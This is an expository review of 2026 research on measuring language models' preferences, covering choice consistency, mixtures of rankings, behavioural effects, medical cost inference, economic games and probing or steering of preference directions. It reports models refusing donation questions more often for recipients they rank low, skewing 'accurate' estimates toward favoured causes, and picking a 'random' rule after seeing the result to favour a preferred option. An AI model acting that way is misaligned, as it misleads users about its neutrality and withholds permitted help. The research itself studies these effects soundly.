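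In one violation, GPT-OSS 20B's choices formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

Combining answers to different prompts could have caused the violations, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and order. The excess shortfall remained, but its size varied widely, with a median of 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas and 0.02 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. Fixing the order leaves any position bias in the data, so these figures may partly reflect it. The artificial data rest on an approximation that works best when scores are close together, which is another reason to treat the smallest excesses with caution.

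Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with independent and identical noise can explain the choices. They take this to rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues used, but that model lets the amount of noise differ between options. Suppose A has a mean score of 2 and B a mean score of 1, both with almost no noise, while C has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A beats B almost always, B beats C 54% of the time, and A beats C only 58% of the time. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though each option has a single mean score.

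Unequal noise can't produce a cycle, however, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is therefore evidence against both equal-noise and unequal-noise models, unless it arose by chance in sampling. A violation without a cycle is evidence only against equal noise.

An incomplete ranking can also produce violations. For example, someone torn between accounting and skydiving stays torn when one job pays slightly more, even though the same raise would settle their choice between two accounting jobs. Failing the test therefore rules out a single score with equal noise, but doesn't show whether to replace it with unequal noise, several objectives, an incomplete ranking or a mixture of rankings.

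### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues favour a mixture of rankings. People who study voting have known for centuries that a group can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. A single agent can have them too if it sometimes follows one ranking and sometimes another. Suppose it follows each of these three rankings a third of the time.

| Ranking, best to worst | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses C over A |
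|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overall rate | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Every choice follows a consistent ranking, but an observer who saw only these rates might call the agent incoherent.

The mixture model allows up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. For each question, it picks set k with probability πₖ, then chooses by a fair coin toss with some probability and by the scores otherwise. The coin toss is there because language models' answers sometimes include a statement that the choice is random, especially in difficult ethical cases.

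Chawla and colleagues summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ), where πₖ is the weight on ranking k. Two rankings with equal weight give 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The table shows their estimates, with an asterisk where the fitting procedure did not converge reliably.

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
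| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

Eight of the 28 estimates are 1.00, so the mixture model needs only one ranking in those cases. One ranking is enough for Gemma 4 31B on everything except jokes. In the car dilemmas, its ranking places saving children and pregnant women above saving executives and criminals.

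The same method gives 2.57 for people's answers to the car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, resembles Gemma 4's ranking. Another, with 26%, ranks doctors, executives and people who obey the law above children and pregnant women. It makes sense to describe these answers as a mixture because they come from many people who disagree.

To test whether the mixture's extra parameters improved prediction, Chawla and colleagues removed all the choices between certain pairs of items, fitted the models to the rest and predicted the missing choices. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

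### What the extra rankings could be

Better prediction is a good reason to use a mixture, but a weaker reason to think that the model has several value systems. For example, it takes about three rankings to fit DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers to factual questions about city populations. Denver is the third-largest city in two of them, which have a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. The model seems to have an unstable belief about Denver's population rather than conflicting values.

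Chawla and colleagues accept this, and describe the extra rankings as structured confusion in factual tasks and as plural values in moral and aesthetic ones. But the statistics look the same in both cases, and they base the different interpretations on the subject of the question. Some of the extra rankings in the car dilemmas could also be confusion, for instance about what a brief description of a pedestrian implies.

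A mixture of rankings also does not explain all the violations. Strong stochastic transitivity failed in nearly every combination of model and task, including most of the eight where the fitted mixture model had only one ranking.

The highest estimates are also the least certain. The researchers tested their method on artificial data with known rankings and report that it works well for up to four rankings and less well for five, although they list simulations only for one, two, three and five. With five, it recovered the main ranking well but was less accurate for rankings with little weight. The model allows at most five rankings, so estimates of 4.89 and 4.86 are close to the maximum. They could mean that there are five rankings, or that the mixture needs all its flexibility to approximate a different kind of pattern.

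Choices between pairs don't fully determine a mixture of rankings. An agent that follows the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half chooses each option in every pair half the time. So does an agent that alternates between B, A, C and C, A, B, or one that tosses a coin for each choice. The method can distinguish these agents only through its assumptions about the form of the noise and the likely size of the scores.

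Some of the hidden rankings may depend on the prompt. Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to choices combined from all four wordings, two of which told the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian. If the model ranks jokes differently when playing a comedian, the mixture will contain an extra ranking. An observer who recorded the prompt could then predict which ranking the model would use, so context-dependent preferences would describe the model better.

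An experimenter could look for a stable hidden ranking by asking about many pairs in a single conversation. If the model picks a ranking at the start and keeps to it, its answers should be more consistent with one another than answers from separate conversations. Greater consistency would not be conclusive, because the model's earlier answers remain in its context and may make later answers agree with them.

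Chawla and colleagues say that the models behave as if they had several rankings, but they don't claim to have found a mechanism. They suggest looking for independent evidence in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

### Moral judgements taken one set at a time

Other evidence counts directly against mixtures. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The seven principles form 21 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair in both orders with six groups of acts, ranging from severe to mild. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

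The experimenters read the probability that the model gave to "1" or "2" as the first word of its answer, instead of asking repeatedly. This avoids sampling error, but it excludes any reasoning before the answer, and models may reach different conclusions when they reason first.

Each of the 60 sets went through three tests. The weakest requires one ranking to agree with the model's more probable choice in every pair, and 36 sets passed. A stricter version requires the model to follow that ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. Only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. A set passes the last test if some mixture of rankings could produce its probabilities, and 13 sets did.

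Wasson and colleagues see little evidence of stable moral rankings in these results. But random choices would rarely pass even the weak test. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose a winner in each of the 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, agree with a ranking. The 60% pass rate is far higher, so there is a good deal of order in the choices, even if the models follow it weakly.

The mixture test relies on the fact that no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Each ranking contains at most two of these three preferences, so in any mixture their probabilities add up to at most 2. The three equally weighted rankings in the earlier example reach exactly 2. An agent that made each choice in the same cycle 90% of the time would reach 2.7, which no mixture can produce.

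This test applies to other models besides the mixture model of Chawla and colleagues. Bradley–Terry and Thurstonian models also imply that random noise puts the options in some order each time, so neither fits a set of choices that fails the test. Taken at face value, 47 of the 60 sets fit none of the three models.

But a set can fail by a tiny margin. Suppose a model chooses A over B with probability 0.99, B over C with probability 0.99, and A over C with probability 0.97. It then chooses C over A with probability 0.03. The probabilities for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.01, so the set fails, although a single ranking describes the model almost perfectly. Wasson and colleagues report how many sets failed but not by how much, so it is hard to tell how badly a mixture or a single ranking describes these models.

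The effect of presentation order is easier to interpret. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the violations. Grok ranked a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven acts in one order and as the second least bad in the other. Neither a fixed ranking of the acts nor a mixture with fixed weights can explain that.

### What averaging creates and hides

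Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and all four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini passed the mixture test on its averages after failing it on all 12 sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged probabilities matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

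Averaging across contexts can also create a cycle. Suppose that in one context a model chooses A over B with a probability of 90%, B over C with 60% and A over C with 90%, which fits the ranking A, B, C. In another context the probabilities are 20%, 90% and 0%, which fits B, C, A. The averages are 55%, 75% and 45%, so the model seems to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although it has a consistent ranking in each context.

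We therefore need to know what an experiment has averaged over. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately average over presentation order, which is reasonable if order only adds a bias unrelated to the outcomes. Averaging over different acts is harder to justify. A model might consistently judge cruelty to animals worse than cheating in an exam, but cheating in a marathon worse than hitting a pupil with a ruler. These would be sensible views about particular acts, and an average ranking of principles would misrepresent them.

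### Accurate predictions from a scale that is wrong

A single score succeeded in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments but failed in later tests. These results are compatible, mainly because the experiments measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the fitted scores picked the option that the model chose more often. Chawla and colleagues tested how often the model chose that option.

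Suppose a model chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The ranking A, B, C predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100%. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict rates of about 75%, 75% and 90%. Each prediction is wrong by about 20 percentage points, and more data would not reduce the error.

Even if exceptions are rare, there can also be many of them, and they can follow a pattern. There are about 20.7 million ways to choose three of 500 outcomes. If 1% of these triples were cycles, there would be roughly 200,000 cycles, and they could all involve the same few outcomes, as the errors about city populations often involved Denver. The overall accuracy would hardly reveal such a pattern.

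The studies also differed in their options and models. An asteroid strike and a kayak differ much more in value than two jokes or two pedestrians, so a single ranking fits choices between them more easily. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had hundreds of billions of parameters, while those in the mixture experiment had at most 35 billion. Neither set of results shows how well a single scale describes the most capable models of 2026 when the options are close in value and the prompt varies.

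A single ranking is good enough to predict which of two very different outcomes a capable model will usually choose. It is less reliable for predicting how often the model will make that choice, or for choices between similar options. Exchange rates are even less reliable, because they depend on exact differences between scores. Before reporting that a model values one life ten times as much as another, an auditor should check that the rate stays about the same when the wording, the order of the options and the other options offered change.

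## Experiments on whether inferred preferences predict other behaviour

A score that predicts which of two outcomes a language model picks may not predict anything else the model does. People who prefer one outcome to another usually work harder for it and recommend it to others. To test whether language models do the same, researchers measure a preference in one setting and look for its effects in another.

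### Liked outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for outcomes they like. They first had seven language models choose between the two outcomes in each of many pairs. Some pairs were political policies, and others were numbers of lives saved among people of different religions or countries, or among animals of different species. Thurstonian scores fitted to some of these choices predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 0.944. The lowest accuracy for any model and type of outcome was 0.889, so a single ranking described each model's choices well.

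The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the promised outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the promised outcomes, judged which piece was better. They compared 8,400 pairs, each in both orders.

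If the models worked harder for outcomes they liked, the pieces written for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. They won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Perhaps the judges could not detect differences in quality, or the models could not vary it. To check, Zhou and Ackerman changed the prompts in other ways. The table shows how often the piece written under the first condition won.

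| Conditions compared | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Liked outcome against disliked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Asking for effort reliably improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations. It also made essays 17 words longer on average, while a liked outcome made them 0.3 words longer. The interval for liked outcomes is consistent with a small effect, but not with one as large as that of replacing "skilled" with "world-class".

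Zhou and Ackerman tested other explanations. The models had room to improve, because pieces written for liked outcomes did no better than pieces written with the ordinary prompt, and pieces written after a request for effort had easily beaten those. Pieces for the liked outcome didn't win more often when the difference in utility between the two outcomes was larger. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

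### Whether a promised reward is a fair test

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same study, objects that the models may have known the sponsor's promise to save pandas was fictional, and that a model could care about pandas and still ignore such a promise. The reply is that harmful outcomes appeared in the same competition prompts and did lower quality, and that the models' written reasoning showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion.

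The result for harmful outcomes shows that the models registered what the prompt promised, but not that they believed it. One of the harmful outcomes was funding for research on bioweapons that target ethnic groups. Developers train models not to help with such things, and this training could make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, even if the model doesn't believe the promise. The models' written reasoning is more relevant to whether they believed it, although a model might doubt a scenario without writing that down.

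An experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that hypothetical consequences can matter. Models were asked for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts reversed the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would help the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro helped the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

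These donations were as hypothetical as the sponsor's, but they changed the models' answers. The two experiments used different models, and the difference between a good and a bad cause may be stronger than the difference between two places in a fitted ranking. The tasks also gave the models different ways to affect the outcome. A model can decide the bet by changing one number, whereas to win the competition it has to write a better essay than it usually would, and that essay might still lose.

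Training may also have taught models to write well whatever is at stake, in which case they wouldn't have learned to save effort for outcomes they like. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that even a strongly worded demand for effort didn't improve scores on standard tests of science, maths and programming. The demand did improve essays, which shows that the judges could recognise better writing. But a model can follow an instruction to try harder without wanting anything, so the improvement doesn't show that a model with a desire would write better to satisfy it.

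Zhou and Ackerman's results are good evidence that these preferences did not act as incentives for the models they tested, in the tasks they used. The post also suggests that seemingly misaligned preferences are likely not a safety concern. That doesn't follow, because a preference could distort a model's advice without affecting how hard it works.

### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) looked for such distortions. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, asked five unnamed frontier models to compare every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, then to rank half of the recipients directly. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship.

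In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to donate to. Rankings based on this advice correlated with the models' preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

This is similar to the original measurement, since both ask the model to pick one of two recipients. To reduce refusals, the researchers also acknowledged in the prompt that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Even so, someone who asks one of these models where to donate will get an answer that closely follows the model's own ranking.

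Slama and colleagues repeated each question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models gave as their reason that the choice was a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals about their least preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 96–99% for their most preferred quarter.

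The results were less consistent when the models answered factual questions. The user said that each correct answer to a yes-or-no question about a short text would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One model showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship.

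Even the clearest effect was tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation can still be 0.64 because it measures how consistently accuracy follows the ranking, not how much accuracy changes.

Slama and colleagues found no effect in longer tasks that required tools, including hacking challenges. They compared only the five most and five least preferred recipients and say the test could have missed a small difference. They suggest that training to be helpful may override preferences when a task is presented as helping someone. Alternatively, the rankings may reflect associations learned from text, which make a model's answers consistent but have little influence on its other behaviour. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum to measure automatic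 responses, so the study doesn't show whether a model that deliberates would act on its preferences more.

### How much freedom the task leaves

Preferences may influence a model's behaviour more when the task leaves it more freedom. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, then asked the models in separate conversations to choose at random between two of the activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it chose each activity.

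The correlation fell to 0.53 when the model could look up the current time to the microsecond. The model could have chosen fairly by fixing a rule in advance, such as taking the first option when the last digit was even, but it often chose the rule after seeing the time, which let it select the activity it preferred. The correlation was only 0.14 with a tool that flipped a coin, where the obvious rule is heads for the first option and tails for the second.

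The ratings may not reflect only the model's own preferences. They were closely related to its judgements of which activities would be good for the user, and Betley and colleagues can't rule out that the model was trying to help. Two versions of Claude showed no bias when they had the most time to reason.

In a smaller experiment, liking was also related to persistence. Betley and colleagues told models to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient through a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. The correlation between the number of attempts and how much the model said it liked the recipient was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation of 0.42 would arise by chance roughly one time in ten.

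This is some evidence that preferences sometimes affect effort. They may affect how often an AI system tries again after an error more than they affect the quality of its writing, because the instructions don't specify how many attempts are enough.

### Measuring beliefs and costs separately

The decisions so far involved little uncertainty about the facts. When the facts are uncertain, an observer also needs to know the model's beliefs, so *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures beliefs and decisions separately. The researchers gave language models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. They also asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The four sets of cases covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

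Suppose a missed disease has a cost of M and a false alarm a cost of F, and the model believes that the patient has the disease with probability p. Diagnosing the disease is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Ruling it out has an expected cost of pM. The model is indifferent between the two when these are equal, which means that

M/F = (1 − p)/p.

A model that is indifferent at p = 0.2 therefore treats a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm, while one that is indifferent at p = 0.5 treats them as equally bad.

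A wrong guess about the model's belief leads to a wrong claim about its values. Suppose a model treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, and is undecided about a patient because it thinks the risk of disease is 50%. Medical records put the risk for such patients at 20%. An observer who assumes that the model agrees with the records will conclude that it treats a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm. A developer might then try to change the model's values when it needs better information about the risk.

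The option to defer adds a third penalty. If the penalty is 4 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring, the model should rule out the disease when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between. An observer who finds these two thresholds can calculate the ratios of the three penalties. But if a model always defers, the observer can't see its thresholds and learns only that it gives deferring a low penalty relative to the two errors. With the basic prompt, some of the models came close to always deferring.

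Yamin and colleagues allowed for inconsistent decisions by assuming Boltzmann noise and fitted the costs that made each model's decisions most likely. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often a model's actual decision was the one with the lowest expected cost, given its stated belief. The first column of results uses the costs the model reported, and the others use costs fitted to its decisions.

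| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs, basic prompt | Fitted costs, model's own probability in the prompt | Fitted costs, true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The models' descriptions of their own values predicted their decisions poorly. They usually overstated how much more weight they gave to avoiding a missed disease than to avoiding a false alarm, and asking about a specific patient didn't reliably make their descriptions more accurate.

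The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the same decisions. Two ratios can't match a large and varied set of decisions by luck, but they can easily match the decisions of a model that nearly always defers. Interpreting a score of 82% therefore also requires knowing how often the model made its most common decision.

The method also assumes that the model acts on the probabilities it states. When Yamin and colleagues added random errors that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical fitted ratio for the basic prompt changed by at most 2.5%. Consistent errors are a bigger problem because they don't cancel out as random ones largely do. If a model says 20% whenever it acts as though the risk is one in three, an observer will infer a ratio of four when the real ratio is two. Asking for the probability in a different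 way led to similar ratios, which is reassuring, though both ways could have the same bias.

### When the prompt changes

If fitted costs describe something stable about a model, they should help to predict what it will do when its instructions or information change. Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, then fitted new costs to their decisions. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the requested ones, but some moved too little and others too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's ratios moved the wrong way most often.

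The original fitted costs predicted moderately well how much these instructions would help. The predicted improvement, calculated by assuming that each model would adopt the requested costs exactly, had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the calculation used costs fitted after the instruction. This second calculation uses the decisions it is meant to explain, so it is not a forecast, but it shows that a change in costs summarises the effect of the instruction well.

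The forecasts failed when the prompt supplied the true probability of disease. They were based on the assumption that a model's beliefs and preferences are independent, so the added information would correct its beliefs without changing its preferences. The predicted improvements had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual ones. The models deferred less when given the probability, as if they had become more averse to deferring.

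Refitting the costs after the prompt changed gave a correlation of 0.75. A scalar cost function could therefore describe the decisions under either prompt fairly well, but the costs inferred from one prompt did not carry over to the other, even though the patients and the possible decisions were the same.

### Preferences and planning in games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a model's preferences and its decision errors together, to avoid mistaking poor planning for a preference. In the study, three open models played three games that set self-interest against other concerns. In one, two players contribute to a fund that benefits both. In another, they risk a loss if their joint contributions are too small. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse.

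Planning and generosity can look alike. Suppose that each token a player contributes to the fund returns 0.5 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner. In a single round, a player who contributes a token loses 0.5 tokens overall, so a selfish player keeps it. An observer would infer that a player who contributes puts at least 38% of the weight on the partner's payoff, because at that weight the partner's gain (0.38 × 0.8) roughly balances the player's loss (0.62 × 0.5).

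Suppose there is another round and the partner always copies the player's last contribution. If the player contributes a token now, the partner will contribute one in the next round, which gives the player 0.8. The player gains 0.3 overall, so even a selfish player that plans ahead should contribute. An observer who thinks the player considers only the current round will mistake this for generosity.

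The model that Abels and colleagues fit has two parts. The first is a utility function, which adds up the player's payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between them and the effect on the environment, each with its own weight. The second describes how the player turns this utility into choices. It includes a discount on later rounds, Boltzmann noise and a tendency to repeat the previous action. The probability of action a is

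P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full(a) + ωP_one(a)] + ε/n.

Here P_full is the probability if the player considers all remaining rounds, and P_one is the probability if it considers only the current one, which happens with probability ω. The player picks one of the n actions at random with probability ε.

Fitting both parts together allows for several explanations of a low contribution, such as selfishness or short-sightedness. The experiment also varied the number of rounds from one to five, which helps to distinguish these explanations because planning ahead makes no difference in a single-round game. The prompt stated the rule the partner followed, so the observer didn't have to guess what the language model expected the partner to do.

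The joint model predicted new choices in the same game better than simpler versions did, including one that assumed optimal planning. Models fitted in one game also predicted choices in the others to some extent. But preferences estimated from 15 sets of economic choice tasks, most of them established tests, did not consistently predict behaviour in the games, although the tasks measured the same concerns.

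This may be partly because answers to such tests depend on how the experimenter presents them. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most of the language models they studied preferred equal splits in simple allocation games, more strongly than people do in similar experiments. Hiding the social context shifted the models' choices towards maximising payoffs. The three games are also more like one another than like a questionnaire, since they all involve repeated rounds, the same number of tokens and a partner with a known rule. Some of the success in predicting one game from another could therefore come from habits of play rather than stable values.

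Abels and colleagues also gave the language models 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about their own payoff or giving equal weight to equality and the environment. The inferred preferences broadly matched these priorities, but the exact weights varied between models and games. The results are therefore better evidence that a persona puts the environment first than that it values the environment exactly twice as much as money.

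The utility function in this work still assigns a single number to each outcome. The improvement over simpler versions came from modelling the player's decision-making more realistically, so it isn't evidence that the player's values need a richer description.

### Where a task-specific scalar predicts well

The most useful scalar models in these experiments are fitted to the same kind of decision they are meant to predict. A hospital that wants to know when a diagnostic assistant will defer could use past cases to estimate the assistant's beliefs and the weight it gives to each outcome, then test those estimates on later cases. Asking the assistant to describe its own priorities would be a poor substitute. If a software update started adding a risk score to each prompt, the hospital would have to estimate the weights again, even if the assistant hadn't changed.

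A ranking of a model's preferences, without exact numbers, can be enough to predict its behaviour when the new question is almost the same as the one used to infer the ranking, as with advice about donations. The ranking is much less useful for predicting how well a model will write or how accurately it will answer, where training pushes the model to do well whatever it prefers.

The test cases should therefore differ from the fitted ones in the same way that the intended use will. Zhou and Ackerman measured their accuracy of 0.944 on new pairs of outcomes in the same kind of questionnaire, but the scores failed to predict the quality of the models' writing. Someone who plans to use inferred values in a new setting should set aside whole tasks and prompt formats for testing, as well as individual choices.

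## Evidence from inside the network

A score fitted to a model's choices may only summarize its behavior, just as a reward function can be fitted to the behavior of a bottle cap. The score would also describe part of how the model chooses if the network computed something like it before choosing. Researchers can look for this computation by recording the numbers a language model calculates and changing them while it runs.

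### Probes and steering

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 of them, and after each layer every token has a list of 5,376 numbers, called its activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts something they have measured separately, such as how much the model prefers a task.

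A probe has so many weights that it can succeed by memorising the labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check in which researchers give words random labels. If a probe can learn these too, its success with the real labels may be memorisation. Even a probe that passes shows only that the information can be read from the network. For instance, if a model usually picks maths problems, a probe can predict its choices by detecting maths, whether or not the network represents how much it favours a task.

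Steering tests whether the network uses the signal. The experimenter adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations and sees whether the model behaves differently. Suppose a network has only two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe's weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding the weights once changes the activations to 2.6 and 1.8, which raises the score to 3. If later layers use this score to choose tasks, the model should pick the task more often. The experimenter can also remove the probe's direction from the activations, so that every task gets the same score, and see whether the model can still choose.

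### A signal that tracks task choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two tasks and complete the chosen one. The tasks included real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. The researchers fitted a Thurstonian score to each task, then trained a probe to predict this score from the activations at the end of a prompt that contained only that task. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

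A commenter on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, suggested that the probe might only detect what the model will write about next. But the probe runs on prompts that don't offer a choice between tasks, so it can't be detecting which of two options the model has picked.

The probe could still be detecting topics. To check this, the earlier report trained probes on all topics but one and tested them on the one left out. The correlation was 0.82 for Gemma and 0.63 for its base version, which had not been trained as an assistant. It was 0.35 for a small embedding model, which turns a text into numbers that describe its meaning. Another commenter objected that this embedding model was too small for a fair comparison, and a much larger one nearly matched the base version. Gemma's advantage over a good embedding model is therefore about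 0.2, compared with 0.47 over the small one.

Better evidence comes from changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues used prompts such as "You hate cheese" and then offered a maths problem about cheese. Across such tasks, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.86 with changes in the model's choices. In another test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in one sentence, which said whether the character liked or disliked something. Out of 50 tasks, the probe picked out the one related to that sentence in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions of the sentence mention the topic, so a probe that detected only the mention could not have produced these results.

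### Control without necessity

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations of one task's words and subtracting it from the activations of the other's. Gemma was 94 percentage points more likely to choose a task under the strongest push towards it than under the strongest push against it. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 points. Much of the difference is probably because it used a probe from layer 31, while a later scan found that steering works best at layer 23.

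The same method hardly worked on Qwen. The largest shift was 6 points, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences slightly better than Gemma's. This pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, but it is not unusual for a probe to predict well and steer weakly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the directions that work best for probing concepts such as truthfulness steer weakly. These directions are largely different from the difference between the two classes' average activations.

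After the researchers removed the probe's direction from Gemma, it made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs, even when they removed the direction at layer 23. Removing a random direction instead reduced agreement to as little as 75%. The network can therefore choose without the probe's direction, even though a strong push along it can decide a choice. Gilg and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that many other directions contribute to the choice. They also allow that removing any single direction may be too small a change to matter, but that fits poorly with the effect of removing random ones.

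A further experiment looked for a representation of the choice itself. The researchers showed Gemma a pair of tasks in one order, recorded the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn, and copied them into a run with the opposite order. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases. In a follow-up, the copied activations reversed about 84% of choices when the second prompt contained the original pair, and still reversed about 31% when it contained two unrelated tasks. Part of what the network stores at this point therefore seems to be an instruction to pick the first or second option, regardless of the task, which an observer could easily mistake for a score for a task.

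### A scalar that is partly built in

A probe trained to predict one number per task could be highly accurate even if the network doesn't reduce its options to one score. Suppose a network had separate signals for how interesting and how harmless a task is, and combined them differently in different situations. A probe trained on a single set of utilities would find an average of the two signals, which might still predict most choices well.

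Gilg and colleagues claim that a preference direction exists, not that it is the only one. When they removed the first probe's direction and trained another probe on what was left, it predicted preferences about familiar topics almost as well. Only the first direction worked well on unfamiliar topics, which suggests that the later ones mostly reflect particular subjects. But when they changed the persona, the second direction predicted the new preferences nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

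Stronger evidence for a built-in scale would come from a method that doesn't start with utilities. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose 175 statements on topics such as abortion. Without using the model's answers, they then applied principal component analysis to its activations to find the direction along which they varied most. This first component accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions. No other component they examined had a correlation above 0.3.

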